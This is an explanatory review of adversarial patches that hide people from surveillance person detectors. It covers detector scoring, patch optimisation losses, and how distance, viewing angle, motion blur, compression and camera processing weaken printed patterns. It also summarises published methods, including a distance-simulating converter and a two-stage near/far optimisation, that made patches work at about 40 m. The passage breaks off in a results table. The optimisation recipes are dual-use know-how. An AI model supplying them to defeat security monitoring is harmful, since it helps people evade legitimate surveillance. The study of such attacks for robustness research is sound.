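# How surveillance cameras weaken adversarial patterns: distance, angle, blur, compression, exposure and infrared

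## How adversarial patterns work and what a surveillance camera does to an image

An adversarial pattern is a printed design, worn on clothing or carried on a board, that is computed to cause a particular mistake in image-recognition software. A flat pattern of limited size is called an adversarial patch. The patterns that matter for surveillance cause a person detector, the program that draws a box around each person in a picture, to miss the wearer. A human guard looking at the same picture still sees the wearer clearly, as well as the garish print.

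Researchers compute most of these patterns on photographs, and test many of them on photographs too. The photographs are mostly sharp and well lit, and the people in them fill much of the frame. In images from a fixed camera above a shop entrance or a car park, people are small and seen from above, movement and compression blur the detail, and there is no colour at night. Whether a pattern still works in these images depends on how the detector uses an image and how much of the pattern the camera preserves.

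### From pixels to a box

YOLOv2, a 2016 model from the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, shows how a detector works. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks this model. YOLOv2 passes the picture once through a network of learned filters, which reduces it to a grid 32 times smaller on each side. Each grid cell has five candidate boxes. For each box, the network outputs a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class of object it can recognise, including "person". A 640 × 640 pixel picture gives 20 × 20 cells and so 2,000 candidates, nearly all of them useless. The software discards every candidate below a confidence threshold, which the operator can set. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap on one person, it keeps the best one.

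If the best box on a person scores 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, the alarm or tracker receives no detection of that person.

Newer detectors arrange their output differently. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two modes, one that returns at most 300 finished detections and one that returns 8,400 candidates, each with four box values and a score per class but no separate objectness score. According to the overview *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, last revised September 2026), the larger versions of YOLO27 replace the dense grid of candidates with a transformer that produces a set of boxes directly. All of these models still give each box a score that an adversarial pattern could be designed to lower.

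A detector computes a score through millions of multiplications and additions on pixel values, and calculus shows how to change each pixel slightly to lower that score. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train a detector, holding the pictures fixed and adjusting the network's internal weights. Computing an adversarial pattern instead involves holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pattern's pixels. After many rounds, the network's response to the printed area outweighs its response to the head, arms and legs around it. It is much harder to explain why one arrangement of colours does this and another does not. Thys and colleagues say it is very hard to understand even why a network recognises a person in an ordinary picture. Part of the explanation is that the detector learned from ordinary photographs, so its training never penalised a low score for a person behind such a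 print.

### The 2019 patch

The patch by Thys and colleagues in Leuven is a board of about 40 by 40 centimetres, held in front of the body. Earlier work had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People vary in clothing, build and pose, and have no fixed spot for a pattern, so the group used many real pictures of full-length pedestrians from the INRIA dataset. They did not use two larger datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, because a single hand can be labelled as a person there.

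Their method first runs YOLOv2 over the photographs to find the people. It pastes the current version of the patch onto each person at a fixed place in the box, runs the detector again, and changes the patch so as to reduce a total of three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score left in the picture, and reducing it hides the object from the detector. $L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is higher for a speckled patch than for a smooth one. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of these two penalties. Both penalties are there to help the design survive printing, but the total variation penalty also discourages the finest texture, which a camera loses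 first.

Before each run of the detector the method also alters the pasted patch at random. It rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, scales it up or down, adds noise, and shifts brightness and contrast. This is a form of expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced to solve a problem with earlier adversarial images: they worked as exact files and often stopped working after a slight turn or a change of light. The remedy was to stop optimising for one image and to optimise for the average over a whole range of altered images. For an image $x'$ that a classifier should mistake for class $y_t$, the quantity to maximise becomes

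$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

where $T$ is the chosen range of alterations, $t$ is one alteration drawn from it, and the second part keeps the altered image close to the original $x$. (A patch for hiding people has no need of the second part, since anyone may see the print.) The best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints. A baseball made in the same way came out as an espresso in 59.

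Athalye and colleagues found that protecting a pattern against a wider range of alterations generally requires a larger, more visible change to the image. They also concede that nobody can specify the true range of physical conditions without a perfect model of the physics, so the designer has to use an approximation. The approximation worked well for the turtle, but a pattern computed this way is protected only against the alterations the designer included and similar ones. Thys and colleagues mention that a camera may blur the patch and that viewing angles differ, yet their four random changes include neither blur nor a slanted view. Such omissions are typical. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) fit the whole field into one scheme, which combines a loss for the detection task, a loss for physical constraints such as printing, and a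 simulated imaging step. Their examples of that step are random changes of brightness, blur, size and position.

The Leuven group measured recall, the share of people that the detector still finds, at a threshold of 0.4. They treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered INRIA test photographs as the truth, so recall without a patch is 100% by definition. The objectness patch lowered recall to 26.46%. A patch that lowered only the class score reduced it to 77.58%, and one that lowered the product of the objectness and class scores reduced it to 39.31%. Even a square of random noise, with no optimisation, reduced recall to 87.14%.

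All of these figures come from patches pasted into photographs by software, under the same random changes as in training. The group also printed the patch and filmed people holding it, but that test was qualitative. The paper shows stills, reports that the patch "seems to work quite well" and notes that holding it in the right position seems quite important. It does not give a count of frames or list distances. So although the 2019 result is good evidence about YOLOv2, it is rather weak evidence about surveillance cameras.

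### Two ways to count a success

Later studies mostly report an attack success rate, but not all define it the same way. *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 − TP/GT, where GT is the number of people present and TP is the number the detector finds while the pattern is in view. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 − TP′/TP, where TP is instead the number found without the pattern and TP′ is the number found with it. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) uses the second definition with different symbols.

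Suppose 100 people walk past a poor camera, and the detector finds 60 of them without patterns and 45 with patterns. The first formula gives 1 − 45/100, or 55%, and the second gives 1 − 45/60, or 25%. The first would give 40% even if nobody wore a pattern. The two formulas would agree if the detector found all 100 people without patterns, so the choice between them matters little on good photographs but a lot when people are far from the camera, as at the far end of a car park.

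This happened in a supplementary test by Cheng and colleagues, where people carrying no patch scored an "attack success" of 29% at 45 metres and 98% at 50 metres because the detector was missing them at those distances. The pattern scored 65% at 45 metres. The second formula turns that into about 51%, since the detector found 35% of people with the pattern and 71% without a patch. At 50 metres the formula has almost nothing to divide by, because the detector found only 2% of people without a patch. The first formula is useful to an operator who wants to know how many people go unseen for any reason, while the second isolates what the pattern contributed. For judging what a camera does to a pattern, the first can mislead badly, because its rate rises as the picture gets worse even if the pattern has stopped having any effect.

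Neither formula defines what counts as detecting a person. Studies usually require the detector's box to overlap the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. A stricter rule can count a person as missed just because the box was drawn inaccurately. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on roadside pedestrian detectors, a plain white patch "succeeds" against YOLOv2 in 16.95% of cases under the usual rule, and in 98.86% if the overlap must reach nine tenths. Even the usual rule can overstate success. Clothing that Cheng and colleagues designed to fool the detector YOLOv5 had a success rate of 76% under that rule, but 38% when they lowered the required overlap to zero, because the detector was putting small boxes on human-like shapes in the print. Those boxes would have set off an alarm that reacts to any person box.

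Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, address the white-patch problem with a stricter version of the second formula. They first cover each person with a plain grey square, keep only the pictures in which the detector still finds the person, and count how many of those people it misses when the adversarial patch is used instead. They trained new patches for each detector, using much the same method as Thys and colleagues, and reached success rates of 78.3% on YOLO11s, 65.3% on YOLO26s and 61.9% on RT-DETRv2. The weakness therefore persists several generations after YOLOv2. The study also includes photographs of people in adversarial shirts made for earlier detectors, but the current models it tests find the wearers in 95 to 100% of them. Liang and colleagues, too, applied every patch digitally, so their results don't show how a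 camera would affect the patches.

### From the scene to the detector

A surveillance system passes an image through a long series of devices and programs, called the imaging chain, each of which discards some of the image's information.

First, the lens spreads light from each point in the scene over a small disc, so details finer than the disc blur together. Many cameras add an anti-aliasing filter, which deliberately blurs the image. Cheng and colleagues explain that this filter removes detail too fine for the sensor to sample correctly and so prevents false moiré stripes. A day-and-night camera also has a filter behind the lens that blocks infrared. After dark, the camera moves this filter aside and uses infrared lamps to light the scene, and the picture loses its colour.

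Each light-sensitive cell on the sensor averages the light that falls on it, so a checkerboard finer than the cells turns into even grey. In most colour cameras, each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Exposure control sets how long the cells gather light and how much the camera amplifies the result. Too much exposure turns the bright parts of a print uniformly white, while too little leaves the dark parts obscured by noise. A long exposure at dusk also blurs anyone who is walking.

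The image signal processor (ISP) turns these readings into a finished picture. It fills in the missing colours from neighbouring cells, removes noise, balances the colours and usually sharpens the edges. Fine printed texture can look like noise, so the noise filter may smooth it out too. Colour balancing shifts the hues away from those the designer computed.

The video encoder then discards the most data, because full-HD colour video at 25 frames a second amounts to about 1.2 gigabits per second before compression, and a surveillance stream often has to fit into a few megabits per second. The encoder stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling), divides the picture into blocks and rounds away the weakest fine detail in each, and stores most frames only as differences from neighbouring frames. The decoder rebuilds complete frames from what is left, but it cannot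 restore the lost detail, and it often smooths the joins between blocks as well. Some installations also send the detector a second, low-resolution stream and keep the better one for the recording. Software then shrinks the frame to the detector's input size. The detectors in the tests by Liang and colleagues take 640 × 640 pixels, so a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to a third of its width and nine pixels become one. The number of pixels that fall on the pattern before this shrinking depends on the pixel density, which is the number of pixels that cover a metre at the person's distance.

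Most of these losses affect fine detail and colour. A person is still recognisable as a person without either, but the patches that Liang and colleagues trained against detectors are full of fine, high-frequency texture. This gives some reason to expect the losses to harm the pattern more than they harm detection.

Until recently, hardly anyone who designed adversarial patterns accounted for how a camera turns a scene into a digital image. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier methods for hiding people from detectors and find that none of them models this step. Their own simulation covers the ISP but leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Wei's conference slides for the work list a simulated lens and tests with industrial cameras, including a Hikvision model, as future possibilities. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance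 Systems*, still count distance and variation between cameras among the unresolved gaps in testing.

Doubts about whether printed patterns work in real viewing conditions are nearly as old as the patterns. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) suggested that a car would misread a doctored stop sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and thought that if not, such patterns might be no more than a curiosity. But *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports attacks on image classifiers that target the camera's processing too. Computed through the optics or the ISP of one particular camera, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on that camera and had no effect on others running the same classifier. More random variation in training does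 not replace a model of the camera. When Cheng and colleagues made the random colour changes and noise three and then ten times stronger, the average success of the printed patches at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres fell from 22% to 10% and then 8%.

The evidence on distance, angle, processing and infrared could show either that the imaging chain defeats adversarial patterns in general, or that it defeats only those designed without accounting for it. In the second case, the protection lasts only until a designer uses a good enough model of the camera to compute the pattern.

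## How much of a pattern can reach the image: calculations for distance, angle and movement

Geometry sets an upper limit on how much of a printed pattern a camera can record, even before noise and compression remove more detail. The calculations here assume a fixed camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a lens that covers 90° horizontally. A person carries a square patch 40 cm wide and at first stands still, facing the camera, which is mounted at chest height.

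### Distance

At a distance of $d$ metres, a lens with a horizontal angle $\theta$ takes in a strip of the scene $2d\tan(\theta/2)$ metres wide. Dividing the picture's width in pixels, $N$, by the width of that strip gives the pixel density:

$$\rho = \frac{N}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

For the example camera $\tan 45°$ is 1, so the density is $960/d$ pixels per metre, and each doubling of the distance halves it.

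| Distance | Pixels per metre | Width of patch, full frame | Width of patch, frame shrunk to 640 pixels | Width of a 16 cm face, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 192 | 77 px | 26 px | 31 px |
| 10 m | 96 | 38 px | 13 px | 15 px |
| 20 m | 48 | 19 px | 6 px | 8 px |
| 40 m | 24 | 10 px | 3 px | 4 px |

The number of pixels the patch covers falls with the square of the distance, from about 5,900 at 5 m to 92 at 40 m. Shrinking the frame reduces those 92 to about 10.

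Designers work at a much finer scale than this. Cheng and colleagues printed a patch of 200 × 133 coloured squares on a 72 × 50 cm sheet, which makes each square about 3.6 mm wide. The example camera has at least one pixel per square only up to 3.5 m. At 10 m, each pixel covers eight squares, and each pixel in the shrunken frame covers 72.

A distance in metres means little without the lens's angle of view and the picture's width in pixels. With a 30° lens, the example camera would have 3.7 times the density, so the patch would span 36 pixels at 40 m instead of 10. A phone with a 70° lens that takes photographs 4,000 pixels wide would record the patch at 40 m as finely as the example camera does at 13 m. This matters when interpreting filmed tests, because researchers often use phones, as Cheng and colleagues did.

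A sharper camera does not always capture more of the pattern for the detector to use. A 4K frame is twice as wide as a 1,920-pixel one, but if the software shrinks the whole frame to 640 pixels wide, the patch at 10 m is still 13 pixels wide. The extra detail reaches the detector only if the detector accepts a larger image or the software cuts the frame into tiles and examines each one separately.

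### The sampling limit

To record a row of stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of one light and one dark stripe. This is called the sampling limit, or Nyquist limit. At 10 m the example camera has 96 pixels per metre, so the narrowest pair it can record is 2/96 of a metre, or about 2.1 cm. At 40 m the narrowest pair is 8.3 cm, and fewer than five pairs fit on the patch. In the shrunken frame, the narrowest pair at 40 m is 25 cm, so the patch has room for little more than one.

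Finer stripes fade because each pixel averages the light from a small square of cloth, whose width $w$ is $1/\rho$. If the stripes shade smoothly from light to dark and one pair is $p$ wide, the fraction of their contrast that remains is

$$M = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi w/p)}{\pi w/p}\right|$$

At the sampling limit, where $p = 2w$, 64% of the contrast remains. None remains when a pixel is exactly as wide as one pair, so the cloth appears as one flat colour.

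Between these two points the stripes remain faintly visible, but at the wrong width. Suppose each pair of stripes is 1 cm wide, or 100 pairs per metre. At 7 m the camera has 137 pixels per metre, too few to resolve them, and the image has 37 broader pairs per metre at a third of the original contrast. This is aliasing, which causes moiré stripes. The false stripes also shift whenever the wearer moves, so a designer can hardly rely on them. At 10 m only 4% of the contrast remains, and the cloth looks almost plain.

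Colour detail is lost sooner because, on most colour sensors, red-sensitive and blue-sensitive cells each sit in only every second row and column. At 10 m, the finest pair of red and black stripes that such a sensor can sample is therefore about 4 cm wide rather than 2 cm.

Real cameras keep less detail than these limits allow. The anti-aliasing filter and the sensor cells blur the image on the sensor by the same amount at every distance, so the blur takes up a larger share of a distant person's image. Cheng and colleagues photographed printed images at seven distances from 4 to 40 m and compared the photographs with the digital originals, shrunk to the same size. With shrinking alone, their error measure rose from about 0.11 at 4 m to 0.16 at 40 m. When they also simulated haze, the filter, the sensor and the camera's picture adjustments, the error stayed near 0.11 at every distance. A pixel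 count therefore overestimates the detail a camera keeps, especially at long distances.

### The densities that installers plan for

Installers use the pixel density levels in IEC 62676-4, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, to help choose cameras and lenses. The current edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), replaced the six levels of 2014 with seven. Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026), a white paper from a camera maker, describes what each level should allow a viewer to do. The last two columns below apply the levels to the example.

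| Level | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can make out | Example camera reaches it up to | Width of patch at that density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | whether something is moving | 48 m | 8 px |
| Outline | 40 | its direction | 24 m | 16 px |
| Discern | 80 | whether it is a person, vehicle or animal | 12 m | 32 px |
| Perceive | 125 | objects and movements, but no personal characteristics | 7.7 m | 50 px |
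| Characterise | 250 | type of person, gait, behaviour | 3.8 m | 100 px |
| Validate | 500 | whether it is a known person | 1.9 m | 200 px |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | identity with high certainty | 0.6 m | 600 px |

These levels apply to people watching a screen. Axis points out that other definitions apply to software, and that light, optics and compression can spoil a picture even when its nominal pixel density is sufficient. The table is used here to show what density an installer probably planned for, not the thresholds at which a detector starts or stops working. According to Axis, the three lowest levels are for guarding outdoor perimeters and terrain. A camera planned only for those levels records the patch 8 to 32 pixels wide, and even at 32 pixels it cannot resolve pairs of stripes narrower than 2.5 cm. A camera planned for checking known faces at a door can resolve pairs 4 mm wide.

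Older installations follow the 2014 levels, under which 250 pixels per metre was enough to "identify" a person. Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* traces that figure to the assumption that a viewer could clearly identify a person who filled the height of an analogue television monitor. The new edition puts 250 pixels per metre at "characterise", two levels below the top, and requires twice as much to check a known person. Axis' online planning tool still offers the 2014 levels as presets, so a camera sold today may follow either edition.

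### Patterns that target face recognition

Some adversarial patterns are meant to confuse face recognition instead of person detection, and these cover far fewer pixels. A face 16 cm wide, the average that Axis assumes, spans about 15 pixels at 10 m in the example camera. The eyes, roughly 6 cm apart, are about 6 pixels apart in the image. A pattern on a strip 1 cm high, such as the front of a spectacle frame, is about one pixel high.

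By that distance the face has lost most of its detail too. The ISO/IEC (2024) standard on biometrics in video surveillance defines a "zone of recognition", the space in front of the camera where conditions are good enough for robust recognition. This zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, partly because some faces in the picture have too few pixels between the eyes. A failed match outside the zone is not evidence that a pattern worked, because the system might have failed on a bare face as well. The pattern is also much sharper inside the zone. At 500 pixels per metre, the strip on the spectacles is 5 pixels high and about 70 long.

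Distance affects a person detector less than it affects face recognition, because the detector can work from the outline of the whole body. A person 1.7 m tall still spans 163 pixels at 10 m and 41 at 40 m. The pattern can therefore become too small to resolve while the person is still detectable. This is much less likely with a face, because the pattern and the features that the software compares are of similar size.

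### A camera above head height

Most surveillance cameras look down. If the camera hangs 5 m above the ground and the centre of the patch is 1.3 m up, the camera is 3.7 m higher than the patch. At a horizontal distance $x$, it looks down at an angle $\alpha$ with $\tan\alpha = 3.7/x$, and an upright patch appears shorter by the factor $\cos\alpha$. The straight-line distance to the patch is also longer than $x$. The values in the table include both effects and apply to a patch near the centre of the picture. The last column is 10 cm times $\tan\alpha$, the height of cloth that the wearer's chin would hide if it jutted out 10 cm further than the cloth.

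| Horizontal distance | Downward angle | Height factor | Patch, width × height | Cloth hidden below the chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 75° | 0.26 | 100 × 26 px | 37 cm |
| 3 m | 51° | 0.63 | 81 × 51 px | 12 cm |
| 10 m | 20° | 0.94 | 36 × 34 px | 4 cm |
| 20 m | 10° | 0.98 | 19 × 19 px | 2 cm |
| 40 m | 5° | 1.00 | 10 × 10 px | 1 cm |

Moving closer to the camera adds detail only up to a point. The patch's height in the image is $384x/(x^2+3.7^2)$ pixels, where $x$ is the horizontal distance to the camera in metres. It peaks at 52 pixels when $x$ is 3.7 m and the camera looks down at 45°. As the person walks closer than that, the patch gets wider in the image but shorter, and directly below the camera only the head and shoulders are visible.

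At 3 m the patch covers plenty of pixels but looks distorted. It appears more than a third shorter, its top edge looks about 7% wider than its bottom edge because it is nearer to the lens, and the chin may cover part of it. A pattern computed for frontal views, such as the 2019 Leuven patch, may fail at this distance even though the camera records it sharply. At 40 m the distortion almost disappears, but the patch is only 10 pixels wide.

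Turning the body has the same effect on a pattern's width. A flat board turned by 60° appears half as wide. Cloth also curves around the body, which hides part of a print completely. On a torso modelled as a cylinder 32 cm across, a print 40 cm wide extends 72° to either side of centre. If the wearer turns by 45°, nearly a fifth of the print passes out of sight, and the cloth near the visible edge of the torso appears too narrow to contribute much. Repeating the pattern all over the garment makes up for the part that passes out of sight, because another copy comes into view as one disappears.

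### Movement during the exposure

Anything that moves sideways during the exposure leaves a smear. The smear's length on the cloth is speed times exposure time, $s = vt$, and multiplying this by the pixel density gives its length in pixels. Someone who walks across the view at 1.4 m/s moves 4.7 cm in 1/30 of a second, or 4.5 pixels at 10 m. In 1/500 of a second, the smear is about 0.3 cm, or a quarter of a pixel. A runner at 4 m/s smears the patch by 13 cm in 1/30 of a second, a third of the patch's width.

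The formula for $M$ above also gives the contrast that remains after a smear, with $s$ in place of $w$. Vertical stripes in pairs 4.7 cm wide vanish at an exposure of 1/30 of a second, however many pixels the camera has. Pairs 8 cm wide, which are well within the sampling limit at 10 m, keep 97% of their contrast at 1/500 of a second and 51% at 1/30. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels by averaging lowers these figures to 77% and 40%. Sideways movement doesn't reduce the contrast of horizontal stripes, because the smear runs along them.

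The smear covers the same length of cloth at every distance, but each pixel covers more cloth as the distance grows. Motion blur therefore removes the most detail at close range, where the camera would otherwise record the most. At an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the walker's smear is 9 pixels long at 5 m but just over one pixel at 40 m, where distance has already removed much of the detail. To keep the smear within one pixel, the camera needs an exposure of 1/270 of a second or shorter at 5 m, and about 1/135 or shorter at 10 m. After dusk, exposures that short may not gather enough light.

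Someone who walks straight towards a camera mounted at chest height leaves almost no smear in the image. If the camera is mounted 5 m high, part of the approach becomes downward movement in the picture. With an exposure of 1/30 of a second, this movement smears the patch by about 7 pixels at a horizontal distance of 3 m and by 1.5 pixels at 10 m.

### What the coarse remainder can do

A pattern can fail to fool a detector even when most of its detail reaches the image, so these calculations can't settle whether the blotches that survive will still work. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested patches against software that finds vehicles from the air. The patches worked by producing false detections that drew the detector away from real objects. In a purely digital test, reducing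 one of them to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. For the example camera, moving from 10 m to 11.2 m away shrinks a pattern by the same proportion and loses hardly any detail.

The same group fixed prints about 1.2 m wide to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it with a drone, mostly from about 120 m. At that distance, the prints looked as small as a 40 cm patch does at 40 m. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked, although close-up phone pictures of the prints did produce false detections. They suspect the change of scale was the cause, but glare and dust may have contributed, and training with random resizing did not help. The detectors were older and the targets were vehicles, so the result applies only loosely to people. It does show that a pattern can fail even when its pixel count looks adequate.

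However, the patch by Cheng and colleagues roughly halved the number of people that YOLOv5 detected at 45 m. In the example camera's image, their larger sheet would cover about 15 × 11 pixels at that distance, though it may well cover more in a phone photograph. They had simulated the loss of detail while computing the pattern, so it had to rely on coarse shapes at long range. Those shapes made the patch less effective close up. In simulations without a remedy for this conflict, one patch worked better near the camera and another worked better far away, and their average success rates were only 56% and 43%.

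## Filming tests at measured distances

Researchers have to test whether the blotches that reach the image still mislead a detector. Since 2019 they have filmed people with printed patterns, mostly from a few metres away, and the patterns' success rate usually dropped quickly as the person moved back. In 2024, one group made a pattern that worked at up to about 40 m by simulating distance more accurately when computing the pattern.

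### Tests within a few metres

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, tested a patch with a live webcam. Unlike the Leuven patch, theirs does not have to cover anyone. It can appear anywhere in the picture and is meant to make the detector YOLOv3 miss every object in view. When they pasted it into photographs, the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score that falls with both missed objects and false detections, dropped from 40.9% to 7.2% at a threshold of 0.5. The "person" class kept the highest score, at 23%. They then printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to the webcam. It also suppressed detections, but had less influence on objects farther away. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to suppress distant detections, and it failed to suppress detections with high enough confidence.

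Lee and Kolter give no distances or counts for the webcam test, and "farther away" seems to mean farther from the patch, not from the camera. They designed the patch to look large, varying its width between 80 and 120 pixels in a 416-pixel-wide picture while computing it. With the example camera from the previous section, a 40 cm patch looks that large only at 0.7 to 1 m.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports a success rate of 47% in outdoor videos of people walking, against 17% for the Leuven patch printed on the same style of shirt. Those videos mix distances, poses and folds in the cloth, so they don't show the effect of distance alone. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) describes a separate test of distance, in which the researchers filmed three people in a T-shirt made for YOLOv2 at seven distances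 from 1.6 to 7 m and took 192 frames at each. The success rate at 7 m was 26%, compared with means of 77% indoors and 71% outdoors for shirts made for the same detector in the study's main videos.

Recent tests with printed patches show a similar decline. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 patches with an iPhone at distances up to 9 m, and the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car started 20 m away and drove towards a person with an A4 sheet on the chest. When the sheet was blank, the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch on it, the researchers report an unbroken run of misses starting at 4 m. Close range mattered to them because they were interested in collisions, but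 few outdoor surveillance cameras are that close to anyone. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 1 to 1.5 m as "moderate distances".

### Simulating what a camera does to a distant pattern

Cheng and colleagues attribute the short range of earlier patterns mainly to the way designers simulated distance. Earlier programs simulated a pattern on someone 40 m away by shrinking it to fit the small figure and pasting it in. A real camera at that distance also records paler colours and softer edges, and then sharpens and adjusts the result. The mismatch grows with distance, so the optimisation produces colours and details that never reach the detector. The group warns that such patterns can make detectors falsely appear safe from attack at long range.

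Their replacement, the Distant Image Converter, takes a close-up image and works out how it would look from a given distance. It starts with haze. Air scatters some of the pattern's light away and adds some light from the sky, so that a colour $I$ seen close up becomes

$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

at distance $d$, where $S$ is the colour of the sky near the horizon and $\beta$ depends on how hazy the air is.

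Next, the converter blurs the image with a round filter to simulate the camera's anti-aliasing filter, then with a square one to simulate the sensor cells. This blur has a fixed width on a real sensor, so the converter widens it in proportion to the distance, giving a pattern at 40 m ten times the blur of the same pattern at 4 m. It blurs the full-size image before shrinking it, because shrinking it first would create false stripes that a real camera's filter prevents.

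Finally, the converter simulates eight adjustments that cameras make to improve a picture, including brightness, contrast, sharpening and colour temperature. Sharpening changes a pattern by adding light and dark bands along the borders between colours.

The converter has only 15 adjustable numbers. The group fitted them so that the converted originals matched photographs of 45 printed images, taken on five days, and kept nine more prints for testing. The group also trained seven neural networks on these photographs, one for each distance, but on the test prints they did no better than simply shrinking the images. The networks probably need far more examples because they have so many parameters and, unlike the converter, don't have the physics built in.

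Removing the picture adjustments, the blur and the haze one after another raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. Haze contributes as much as blur, which is surprising. On a day with 10 km visibility, light from the sky replaces less than 2% of the light from an object 40 m away, and with 2 km visibility it replaces about 7.5%. The haze step may also be correcting other colour shifts, such as those from stray light in the lens.

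The converter also helps explain why stronger random changes of colour and noise made the group's patches less effective. Noise alters each pixel unpredictably, while distance consistently removes fine detail, so a pattern that works despite heavy noise won't necessarily work when blurred.

### Why near and far views need different shapes

Accurate simulation exposed a conflict between near and far views. On the example camera, a blotch 12 cm wide covers 29 pixels at 4 m and 3 pixels at 40 m. A detector responds to shapes of certain sizes in pixels, so the same blotch can affect it quite differently at the two distances. The optimisation can use both coarse shapes and fine texture close up, but only coarse shapes far away, where the texture is beyond the sampling limit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that different coarse shapes work best at 4 m and at 40 m, and that a single print cannot contain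 both sets.

They conjecture that this is why patches computed without a remedy, from different random starting points, each worked better at one end of the range.

Their remedy reserves the coarse shapes for far views and leaves the fine texture to near ones. When the program simulates a near view, it applies a smaller piece of the design to the person. Near views can then change the texture within that piece but can hardly change the overall layout. The program also works in two stages. The first uses mostly distant views and produces a patch $P_1$ with suitable coarse shapes. The second uses mostly near views to refine it into the final patch $P_2$, and adds a penalty for changing the coarse shapes:

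$$L_{\text{stage 2}} = L_{adv} + \sum_b \sigma_b \left\lVert B_b(P_1) - B_b(P_2) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{adv}$ measures how well the detector still finds people, $B_b$ blurs a patch by a certain amount so that only its coarse shapes remain, and $\sigma_b$ sets how strictly the program preserves those shapes. The penalty is largest for the coarsest shapes.

In simulation, the complete method had an average success rate of 73%. Removing the smaller pieces for near views lowered the rate to 66%, and also removing the two stages lowered it to 56%.

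Other designers have since worked on the same problem. *AdvSerial* describes a way to correct for near and far views sampling a texture unevenly during optimisation. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists *RFA-Tex*, a paper from the same year on a "range-flexible" texture for clothing.

### Filming people from 3.5 to 41 metres

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues printed each patch on a sheet of 72 × 50 cm, more than twice the area of the Leuven patch. People held the sheet while the group photographed them with a Xiaomi phone at 3.5, 6, 12, 18, 24, 32 and 41 m. The group had used none of these distances to compute the patch. They ran three trials, each with a different person in a different place, and took about 30 images per distance in each trial. They stopped at 41 m because beyond that the detectors became unreliable even for people without a patch.

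A patch made without the converter or the remedy for the near-far conflict had an average success rate of 22% against YOLOv5. Adding the converter raised it to 65%, and adding the remedy raised it to 74%, so most of the gain came from simulating distance properly. The group also reproduced two earlier designs. T-SEA, meant to fool many detectors, reached 42%, and NAP, meant to look natural, reached 19%. A sheet of random coloured blocks reached 5%. The best patch reached 68% and 72% when filmed with two other phones, although differences between camera models can be much larger than those between phones.

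Clothing covered in a pattern made by the new method reached 76% from the front and back. Clothing made with the method from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* reached 37%, while random prints and ordinary clothes had almost no effect. The gap remains when the results are averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, at 78% and 43%.

The success rate of the YOLOv5 clothing halved when any overlapping box counted as a detection, because its print contained human-like shapes. Under the same rule, the success rates of clothes made for two other detectors fell only slightly, from 71% to 68% against Deformable DETR and from 73% to 67% against RetinaNet.

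### Misses that the pattern does not cause

Averages over seven distances hide how much the results vary with distance. The supplementary test used eight other distances, and the group also photographed people with a random patch and with no patch. The last column below uses the second formula from the opening section, which excludes people the detector would have missed anyway.

| Distance | Missed with the patch | Missed with a random patch | Missed with no patch | Success among people otherwise found |
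|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% | 72% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% | 51% |
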